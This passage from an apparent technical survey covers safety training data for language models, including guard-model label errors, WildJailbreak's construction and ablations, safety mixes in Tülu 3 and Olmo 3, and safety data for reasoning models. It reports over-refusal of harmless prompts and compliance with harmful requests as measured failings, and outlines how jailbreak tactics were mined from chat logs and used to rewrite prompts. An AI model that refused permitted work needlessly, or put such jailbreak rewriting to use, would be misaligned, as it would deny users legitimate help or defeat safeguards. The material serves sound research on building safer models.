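All of these rates depend on the test labels being correct, but many of the labels are doubtful. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful. The training labels came largely from GPT-4. In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's label for whether the response was harmful matched the annotators' majority 82% of the time.

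*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 apparent guard errors on an English benchmark. In 77% of the cases where a guard had apparently missed something harmful, the reviewers decided that the benchmark's label was wrong. Paraphrasing exercises, obvious exaggeration and requests for public information had been labelled as harmful. Nearly all the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the guard. The reviewers had built a guard themselves, so they had a reason to find fault with the benchmark. The 77% applies only to the apparent misses and is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

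Label errors on this scale would considerably change the estimate of how many unsafe responses pass the filter. WildGuard missed 92 of the 282 harmful responses in its test. If 77% of those misses were harmless responses mislabeled as harmful, only 21 true misses would remain, and harmful recall would be 90% instead of 67.4%. One guard would then let through about 100 unsafe responses in the example instead of 326. This correction is probably too generous to WildGuard, since Han and colleagues inspected the items on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, but it does show that 326 is only a rough estimate.

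*GLiGuard* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a smaller manual check of errors on five benchmarks, finding that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. The guard's real mistakes included false alarms over phrases such as "burn it down" in harmless contexts. Röttger and colleagues had suspected in 2023 that chatbots had the same fault. A guard with this fault will discard some of the harmless lookalike examples meant to correct it.

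Some label errors come from combining datasets whose policies differ. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes an attempt to merge nine safety datasets. Translating the old categories into a common taxonomy produced too many mismatches, so the researchers relabelled every example. Three language models judged each one, and their label was kept only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. They agreed on 20,133 examples, and human annotators decided the rest. Requiring unanimity is stricter than taking a majority vote, but it can't detect an error that all three models make.

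### How far to trust a guard's confidence

A developer who sets a threshold on a guard's score wants the score to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of responses scored 0.8 are unsafe. The Qwen team's experiments suggest that calibration depends heavily on the training mix. When the team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and doubled the safe ones, the guard became more permissive, labeling some borderline items safe that it had previously labeled unsafe.

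Probability theory predicts such a shift. Suppose an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, gives a response a 60% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, so the same response now scores below 0.5. Guard developers choose their training mix for convenience or balance, and it rarely resembles the output of a particular teacher. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean quite different things from different guards, and a developer who wants a particular recall has to set the threshold using their own labelled examples.

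Scores can still help decide what people should check. When IBM built its guard, Granite Guardian, it ran an early version on HH-RLHF and picked the 1,000 examples where the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" were closest. Human annotators then labelled these examples for the next round of training (*Granite Guardian*, 2024). Sreedhar and colleagues looked for hard cases by running their reasoning guard four times on each WildGuardMix example. The guard was right all four times on 85% of them. Giving extra weight in training to examples it got right two or three times improved F1 by about half a point.

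A developer could send a guard's least certain verdicts to human reviewers in the same way. That would catch borderline errors but miss unsafe responses that the guard confidently labels safe.

### The 2026 audit of guard training data

One cause of confident errors is a gap in the data that guards learn from. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, Alibaba and two Chinese universities, audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training set of a reasoning guard called GuardReasoner. They counted how often refusals and harmful content occurred together in responses to harmful prompts:

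| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix labels all 10,651 of its refusals as unharmful. This is because developers of such data get the safe responses, mostly refusals, from models with safety training and the harmful ones from models without it. Mixed responses, like the one in the household example that declines and then lists the products anyway, are missing or very rare. A classifier that labelled every refusal safe and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. SFT therefore does little to teach a guard to check anything besides whether a response is a refusal.

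Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on such data can mistake a harmful response for a safe one if it also contains signs of refusal. Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it were much less prone to this. The researchers point to the 5,200 responses added to Aegis 2.0, which show many ways to respond safely besides refusing outright. That explanation is plausible but not proven, because the guards differ in other ways. Training the same base model with and without the added responses would test it better.

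Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven existing guards without retraining them. Keeping the weights fixed, they learned an on–off switch for each attention head and neuron. The training examples included failures of this kind and ordinary cases where the guard's behaviour should stay the same. They permanently turned off the heads and neurons most involved in the failures, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

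On WildGuard's test, the repair cut failures of this type from an average of 16.4% of harmful responses to 3.4%. Average harmful recall on unaltered responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, but F1 barely changed, so the repaired guards probably raised more false alarms. The repair also worked on BeaverTails, which the researchers had not used to choose the units. It requires access to the guard's weights, so it can't be applied to guards that companies offer only as a service. For a new guard, adding varied safe responses and mixed harmful ones to the training data would probably be simpler.

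### What even a perfect guard would pass

A guard that checks only for harm would pass the needless refusal in the bathroom example even if it made no errors. Han and colleagues gave WildGuard a separate refusal label to catch such responses, and Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can also label refusals. A developer can then discard any response that refuses a harmless prompt. WildGuard's F1 was 89% for detecting refusals, compared with 75% for detecting harmful responses. When the Qwen team used only the safe/unsafe verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model's refusal rate rose above 95%.

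Evasive answers are harder to remove because many are neither refusals nor harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues found HH-RLHF replies that were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, and even a perfect guard would pass them. It would also pass a reply to the bathroom question that only recommended reading the labels.

Guards can also let false answers through. Suppose the teacher lists cleaning products to keep apart but leaves out a dangerous pair. The guard receives a taxonomy and the conversation but no correct answer to check the response against, so it may pass the response because it looks like careful safety advice. A model trained on that response would learn to give the same incomplete warning.

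A policy can explicitly forbid some omissions. Llama Guard's taxonomy does this for suicide. If someone expresses an intention to harm themselves, any response that doesn't point them to suitable health resources counts as unsafe, even a supportive one. But the developer has to think of each such rule in advance, and the guard has to detect that something is missing, although most of the unsafe examples it was trained on were unsafe because of something they contained.

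## 2024: Large collections that pair harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and three universities tried this remedy on a large scale in 2024. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with responses, more than 100 times as many as Bianchi and colleagues used. Nearly half of the prompts are harmless. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses.

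The harmless prompts are meant to keep a model from learning the shortcut that Röttger and colleagues suspected, which is to refuse any prompt containing a word such as "kill". If half of the training prompts with that word come with a helpful answer, a model that relies only on the word can do no better than assign refusing and answering a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on that choice is then about 0.69, and it can lower the loss only by using the rest of the prompt. A model could likewise learn to refuse any prompt with the elaborate wording of a jailbreak, so WildJailbreak also includes harmless lookalikes of jailbreak prompts.

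### How the researchers built WildJailbreak

| Part | Examples | Who wrote the prompts | Where the responses came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, told to refuse |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, asked to comply |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral, rewriting plain harmful prompts as jailbreaks | Copied from the plain versions |
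| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, rewriting plain benign prompts in the same way | GPT-3.5, answering the prompt directly |

To generate the plain harmful prompts, the researchers gave GPT-4 five examples in each of 13 risk categories, such as defamation, hate speech and disclosure of private information. They removed near-duplicates and prompts that a classifier labeled harmless. To avoid curt refusals, they told GPT-3.5 to write responses that warn the person and suggest something else to do.

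The plain benign prompts follow the ten types in XSTest or ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as where to download copyright-free books legally. There are as many of them as harmful prompts, but they aren't paired one to one as in XSTest, where each unsafe prompt is a small edit of a safe one. A model trained on WildJailbreak could therefore learn to tell the two sets apart by cues other than harm, such as a topic that GPT-4 happened to use mostly in one set.

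For the adversarial parts, the researchers needed realistic jailbreak wording, which older safety data mostly lacked. They took conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation service from two public collections of chatbot logs. They sent the users' prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept about 16,850 that drew a response Llama Guard classified as harmful. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, starting from 35 that the researchers had identified by hand. Merging similar tactics left 5,688, which involve style, format, genre or invented context. The users' prompts combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample from HH-RLHF.

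GPT-4 or Mixtral then rewrote each plain prompt with two to seven common tactics. The researchers discarded rewrites of harmful prompts that had drifted off topic or that a risk classifier rated low-risk. For benign prompts, they kept only the rewrites that the classifier rated low-risk.

The researchers trained this classifier themselves because Llama Guard made systematic errors on their data. GPT-4 labelled each of the classifier's training prompts four times under different instructions, and they kept a label only if all four runs agreed. GPT-4 also generated many of the prompts that the classifier checked, so a prompt that GPT-4 consistently mislabelled could get through both generation and filtering.

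Copying the refusals from the plain versions saved money and also protected the data, because a teacher model given a jailbreak prompt may itself be jailbroken. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the same rewriting method eventually drew harmful answers from GPT-4 for 80% of a set of test requests, and from GPT-3.5 for 92.5%. For WildJailbreak, GPT-3.5 received only the plain request and an instruction to refuse it, so the jailbreak wording could not affect its response. The drawback is that refusals repeat, with the 132,778 harmful prompts sharing at most 50,050 different ones.

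### What each part contributes

To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and up to 200,000 WildJailbreak examples. They first removed refusals from the general data because some of these responses refused a harmful request and then complied with it.

The table shows the effect of leaving parts out. HarmBench is a public test of harmful requests, used here in plain form. DAN is a collection of jailbreak templates written by people. The WildJailbreak test uses new prompts made with the same rewriting method as the training data.

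| Safety data | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Benign adversarial prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial parts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
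| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Training on plain prompts gave little protection against WildJailbreak's own jailbreaks, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Training on jailbreaks carried over better to plain requests, but the attack success rate on HarmBench was 20.8%, compared with 3.1% after training on all four parts of WildJailbreak.

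When trained without the benign parts, the model refused more than half of the benign adversarial prompts, apparently because it had learned to refuse anything worded like a jailbreak.

More surprisingly, the benign parts also made the model safer against unfamiliar attacks. DAN templates succeeded 36.7% of the time when the model was trained on only the harmful parts, and 14.0% when it was trained on all four. The shortcut would explain this too. A model that recognises jailbreaks by WildJailbreak's style does extremely well on the matching test, where the ASR was 0.2%, but the style helps less against templates written by other people. When harmless prompts share the style, the model has to judge the request itself. *WildTeaming at Scale* does not test this explanation, but the models trained only on adversarial data fit it, with a DAN ASR of 44.3% without the benign prompts and 16.0% with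 them.

The plain benign prompts had a smaller effect. Adding them to the plain harmful ones lowered needless refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, or from 26 prompts to 16. Even this drop may overstate their benefit, since the researchers modelled many of them on XSTest's prompt types.

Needless refusals on XSTest were also rare without lookalikes, unlike in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. The new experiment had 15 times as much general data, which may have taught the model to answer ordinary questions that contain alarming words. The two teams also used different refusals and judges, so the cause is uncertain. Still, large amounts of refusal data do not always cause heavy over-refusal on plain questions.

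### How much data helped, and why older data did worse

In another experiment, the researchers used 150,000 general instructions and varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, drawn equally from the four parts:

| WildJailbreak examples | Share of the mix | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Benign adversarial prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
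| 2,000 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 11.8% | 4.4% | 23.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 28.6% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

The first 2,000 examples brought most of the gain on plain requests, much as Bianchi and colleagues had found. The later examples mattered more for jailbreaks. The DAN attack success rate fell by more than half between 2,000 and 60,000 examples. Needless refusals of benign adversarial prompts also fell over that range, from 8.8% to 3.2%. More safety data therefore did not mean more needless refusals when half of the added data was benign, contrary to the usual view from 2023.

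The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Training on 10,000 plain examples left the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test at 59.4%, while training on 2,000 adversarial examples brought it down to 10.8%.

Adding 200,000 WildJailbreak examples to the training data changed the model's general skills little. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 49.5% to 49.7%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

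Protection varied by type of harm. On HarmBench, training on the 200,000 examples cut the attack success rate from 71% to zero for harassment, but only from 34% to 20% for copyright violations.

The researchers also trained a model on older public safety data: HH-RLHF, DAN prompts, and a preference dataset called Safe-RLHF. Its HarmBench ASR was 66.0%, higher than the 59.1% of the model with no safety data. HH-RLHF alone lowered the ASR to 45.3%, but Safe-RLHF alone raised it to 77.4%.

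This comparison tests the older responses more than the older prompts. The researchers trained on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, and suspected that many of them were poor. Chehbouni and colleagues had found this problem in HH-RLHF. A fairer test of the prompts would have paired them with new refusals from GPT-3.5, as Bianchi and colleagues did in 2023.

### Tülu 3 puts the data into a full recipe

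WildJailbreak's responses soon became dated, but its prompts remained useful. In 2025, for example, the Qwen team used only the two harmful parts in a reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B wrote eight new responses to each prompt (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Other teams used WildJailbreak in SFT, mixed with maths, code and chat data.

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 models are an early example with a fully published recipe. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 SFT examples. Of these, 110,983 (11.8%) came from three safety datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 50,000, WildGuardMix (the guard training data from Han and colleagues) supplied another 50,000, and CoCoNot supplied the remaining 10,983.

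CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, whether because they are harmful or for other reasons. Some are incomplete, such as "translate this" with no text attached. Others ask for something the model cannot do, ask for an answer that nobody knows, or treat the model as a person by asking about its childhood. A flat refusal is rarely the best response to these. CoCoNot also includes contrastive prompts that the model should answer. Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped prevent needless refusals, though they give no separate figure for the effect.

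The team kept existing responses written by people or leading models. GPT-4o wrote new responses to replace those from weaker models, as in WildGuardMix. This step was essential for WildGuardMix because many of its original responses comply with harmful requests, so that a guard model can learn to detect such responses. The team also dropped empty responses and those that mentioned a model's developer, and removed the roughly 1% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix prompts that overlapped with the team's tests.

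To measure the effect of the safety data, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without it. The average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The other 11 scores averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so the data didn't visibly harm other skills. Lambert and colleagues called safety "orthogonal" to the rest of the mix. But they removed all three safety sets together, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each one contributed. They also had held-out tests for every skill except safety, and may have tuned the mix to the six safety tests they used.

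The safety gain from SFT shrank in later training. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score to 87.2, even though some of the DPO prompts came from the same three sets. A final stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks such as maths with answers that a program can check, lowered the score to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's score followed the same pattern, falling from 94.4 to 88.3.

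### The same prompts in Olmo 3

In 2025, the Allen Institute reused the three safety sets for Olmo 3, a family of open models that it trained from scratch. The post-training data is called Dolci. One version is for Instruct models, which answer directly, and another is for Think models, which write a reasoning trace first. The SFT mixes compare as follows, with the Dolci figures from *Olmo 3* (2025):

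| SFT mix | Total examples | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | CoCoNot | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,983 | 11.8% |
| Dolci Instruct | 2,152,112 | 49,965 | 49,373 | 10,957 | 5.1% |
| Dolci Think, 7B model | 2,268,468 | 41,100 | 38,315 | 10,227 | 4.0% |

The number of safety examples in the Instruct mix barely changed, but their share fell by more than half because the team added so much other data. Safety did not decline much. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Instruct models scored 89.5 and 92.1 on the institute's safety tests. These scores do not isolate the effect of the smaller share, since the base models and the responses had also changed.

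The Olmo team found that adding safety data to a small training mix can weaken other skills. The team started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more of one kind at a time. In the Instruct experiments, which used the older OLMo 2 model, adding safety data lowered the average of eight general scores from 29.0 to 27.0. Most of the loss came from a coding test, where the score fell from 23.2 to 14.0, and from an instruction-following test. In similar experiments with reasoning data, adding safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. The finding that safety data is orthogonal to other skills may depend on what else is in the mix and how much of it is safety data.

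An outside test confirms that the Instruct recipe works. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage of training. They used two public sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had a Claude model judge the final answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
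|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct model was safest right after SFT, and its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled afterward. Latif and colleagues found that DPO made both kinds of model less safe, which matches the decline in safety in Tülu 3.

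### Refusals without a guard

Guard models play only a small role in these recipes. The WildJailbreak team used Llama Guard to find jailbreaks in chat logs, but when filtering the dataset it checked only the prompts. Neither *Tülu 3* nor *Olmo 3* describes a guard that checked the safety of responses. The Olmo team filtered out data with faults such as repetition, unfinished reasoning and unclear licences. All three teams relied on the teacher to refuse when it should.

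The risk depends on which prompts the teacher receives. For the harmful parts of WildJailbreak, GPT-3.5 received a plain request and an instruction to refuse, so a guard would probably have found few unsafe responses. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote new responses to the prompts in WildGuardMix, many of which are jailbreaks. Some of those jailbreaks may have worked, and a guard could have caught some of the unsafe responses. WildGuard would be a convenient choice but not an independent one, because it was trained on the same prompts.

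The benign parts have the opposite problem. If GPT-3.5 refused a harmless prompt or answered it vaguely, that response could go into the training data as an example of how to respond to lookalikes. A refusal check like WildGuard's could have caught the outright refusals.

Liu and colleagues' K2 recipe, which appeared in January 2025, addressed both problems by giving the teacher each prompt's type, so the teacher did not have to detect jailbreaks or determine whether an alarming word was harmless. A teacher that follows a wrong label will refuse a harmless request or help with a harmful one, but other developers can inspect the labels because the K2 team released its safety data and documentation.

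On the institute's own safety tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT and the Think model scored 65.8. The choice of teacher may explain part of this gap. The two models learned from largely the same safety prompts, but OpenAI models wrote the responses for the Instruct data, with GPT-4.1 replacing older models such as GPT-3.5. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, wrote both the reasoning traces and the answers for the Think data. The models also differ in their other training data and in whether they reason before answering, so the gap can't be attributed to the teacher alone. Filtering R1's responses with a guard and retraining the Think model would show how much of the gap came from unsafe examples.

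## 2025: Filtered reasoning traces for models that think before answering

Public safety data from before 2025 contained no long reasoning traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes a long trace before each answer, along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 had a stage of safety training, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented none for the smaller models. The older data was poorly suited to developers who wanted to add safety training to them. A model trained on short refusals could lose some of its reasoning ability, and the trace could contain harmful content even when the answer was a proper refusal.

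In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning traces were harmful. They gave R1-family models the harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark and had Llama Guard judge each trace and answer separately. About 64% of the answers were safe, but more than a third of those safe answers followed an unsafe trace. Anyone who can read the trace, as R1's users can, may therefore get harmful content even when the answer is safe.

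Thinking also made the answers less safe. When the researchers made R1-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model, skip its trace, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36% to nearly 100%. In, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*. They found that reasoning models recognise harmful requests about as well as ordinary chat models but comply far more often. Traces learned from maths and code go straight from understanding a problem to solving it, with no step for deciding whether to solve it.

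### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave a name to the loss of reasoning skill that safety training can cause. If $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ is a model's average reasoning score, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards, then the tax, as *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}(\theta)$$

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise.

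Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with responses from one of two datasets. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, every response has the same very short trace followed by a refusal. The responses sampled from SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues' dataset, have long traces. Huang and colleagues measured reasoning by averaging scores on two maths tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and took the harmful test prompts from BeaverTails.

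| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain sample | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's score on these tests by 31 points, to below its level before it learned to reason. Training on the long traces lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time.

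Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. I think their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the setup.

Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone, for five passes, so nothing in the training exercised the model's reasoning. When In and colleagues trained R1 models on DirectRefusal, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 17 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than half a point. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the loss. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found almost no loss of reasoning at a tenth of Huang and colleagues' rate, and a marked loss at higher rates.

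### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had published a way to train the trace itself in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to think through its written safety policies. The process starts from a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data:

1. OpenAI sorts safety prompts by category and puts the policy text for each prompt's category into the model's instructions.
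2. The model writes a trace and an answer. Because it has the policy in view, the trace discusses which rules apply.
3. A reward model that also has the policy in view scores each response, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the prompt, trace and answer.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's new responses.

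Steps 1 to 4 are a form of the context distillation that Meta used for Llama 2, except that the training text includes a trace as well as an answer. Since the trace refers to the policy, the model can reach a low loss only by learning the policy's contents. When asked the bathroom question, for instance, it might recall that the policy allows safety information about household chemicals, and answer in full.

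Unlike an ordinary guard, the judge in step 3 can give a low score to a needless refusal as well as a harmful response, because the policy it reads can specify which requests deserve a full answer.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o and leading models from other companies at resisting jailbreaks and answering XSTest's safe prompts. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Later evidence suggests the method may help. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and ranked OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which had this training, among the three safest. All three write reasoning traces, and the study attributes their safety to reasoning. But the small R1 models also reason and are unsafe without further training, so what a model has learned to reason about probably matters more than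 whether it reasons.

### SafeChain and the missing hard prompts

OpenAI kept its policies and data private. SafeChain, from early 2025, was the first public safety dataset with long traces. Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four parts. R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, wrote five responses to each prompt. Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe. They then picked one response at random for each remaining prompt, which gave them 40,000 examples.

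This rule removes hard prompts. If the teacher answers a prompt unsafely with probability $q$, and the guard makes no mistakes, the prompt survives with probability $(1-q)^5$:

| Chance that a response is unsafe | Prompt survives the all-five rule | At least one of five responses is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |

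A developer who kept any safe response would therefore have had an example for nearly all of these prompts.

R1-70B's results suggest that prompts do vary this much. It gave five responses to each of 50 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and 71.6% of the responses were safe. All five were safe for 52% of the prompts, compared with the roughly 19% expected if every prompt had been equally hard. The model must therefore have handled some prompts safely almost every time and others rarely.

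The rule also cleans the data less than it appears to. Suppose $q$ is 20% and the guard catches 67.4% of unsafe responses, as WildGuard did on its own test. If we ignore false alarms, a response that passes has a 7.5% chance of being unsafe. If the guard's errors are independent, that chance stays the same when four other responses to the same prompt also pass. The rule makes the dataset safer only by dropping prompts that the teacher often answers unsafely.

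False alarms also add up, so a guard that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would remove about 10% of harmless prompts under this rule, mostly sensitive ones. SafeChain kept 88% of the prompts in each of its two benign parts, 74% of the harmful jailbreaks and 69% of the plain harmful prompts. The round total of 40,000 and the identical counts for the two benign parts suggest that the researchers also trimmed the set, so slightly more prompts may have passed the filter than were kept.

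A weaker model can still learn from a prompt that is easy for R1-70B. But *SAVeR²* selects prompts of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the usual algorithm for this, a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. If all the responses are equally safe, the model learns nothing from the safety score.

To test SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two R1 models on it, and on the same prompts with GPT-3.5's responses, which have no traces:

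| Model and training data | Safe, StrongReject | Safe, WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, no added data | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 responses | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| R1-8B, no added data | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 responses | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 17.4% |
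| R1-8B, SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 40.5% |

Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses made the models much safer but cut their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, by more than half. Models fine-tuned on SafeChain largely kept their reasoning ability but still answered more than a third of the harmful prompts unsafely. However, both datasets raised R1-7B's score on HumanEval, an easier coding test, from 39% to above 62%.

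### STAR-1 and the case for scale

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes quality over quantity. The researchers collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public sources, including BeaverTails, and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories. The researchers wrote a policy for each category, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each harmful prompt with the relevant policy in its input.

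GPT-4o then scored every response from 1 to 10 on safety, on whether it applied only the relevant rules, and on whether its reasoning was sound and matched the answer. About 6% of the responses (2,368) scored 10 on all three. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They fine-tuned five R1 models on the result. The safety score is the average share of safe responses on four tests, as judged by Llama Guard, and the reasoning score averages five tests of maths, code and knowledge:

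| R1 model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On the same safety tests, R1-7B scored 67.1% after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% after training on all 40,000, a gain of 3.5 points. It scored 83.9% after training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples with lower GPT-4o scores. Selecting STAR-1 examples with higher scores instead added about 9 points.

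The traces also improved safety, but only for models that already reasoned. When Wang, Tu and colleagues left the traces out, the safety score of the R1 1.5B model fell from 90.3% to 54.1%, and that of the 8B model from 94.6% to 89.5%. Ordinary chat models became slightly safer.

These scores look worse under a stricter judge. Llama Guard rated 87.6% of the STAR-1-trained R1-7B's responses to WildJailbreak prompts as safe. When In and colleagues repeated the training and had several language models vote on the responses, the STAR-1 model was judged to comply with 52.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 80% for the model trained on SafeChain.

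Even a much smaller dataset can raise a reasoning model's safety score, mostly by teaching it to refuse. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on 10 examples from STAR-1, and its average safety score rose from 38% to 98%. But it then answered only 30% of XSTest's safe prompts.

The best argument for more data is that it helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. AltTrain, a dataset of short structured traces built by In and colleagues, comes in several sizes. For R1-7B, growing it from 500 to 3,000 examples cut over-refusal on XSTest from 71.6% to 2.4%, while average compliance with harmful requests rose only from 7.2% to 10.4%. Changing the balance of a small dataset worked much less well. Increasing the number of benign prompts in a set of 1,000 from 100 to 500 cut over-refusal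 to 2% but raised compliance with harmful requests from 14% to 73%.

This fits the earlier results for WildJailbreak, where adding more data also reduced needless refusals. A thousand good examples seem enough for a high safety score but probably not for good judgement about borderline requests.

### Why a strong model's safe answers can fail

Zhang and colleagues found that training on guard-approved reasoning traces can leave a model vulnerable even when the prompts include jailbreaks, so SafeChain's lack of hard prompts may not fully explain its weak results. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had DeepSeek-R1 respond, and filtered the responses with ReasoningShield, a guard designed to judge traces as well as answers. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 of the safe responses and 100 benign examples. For R1-7B, the success rate of PAIR, an attack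 in which another language model keeps rewording the request, fell only from 66% to 54%.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3 look for five faults in the training traces:

- The trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It considers fulfilling the harmful request ("strong vacillation").
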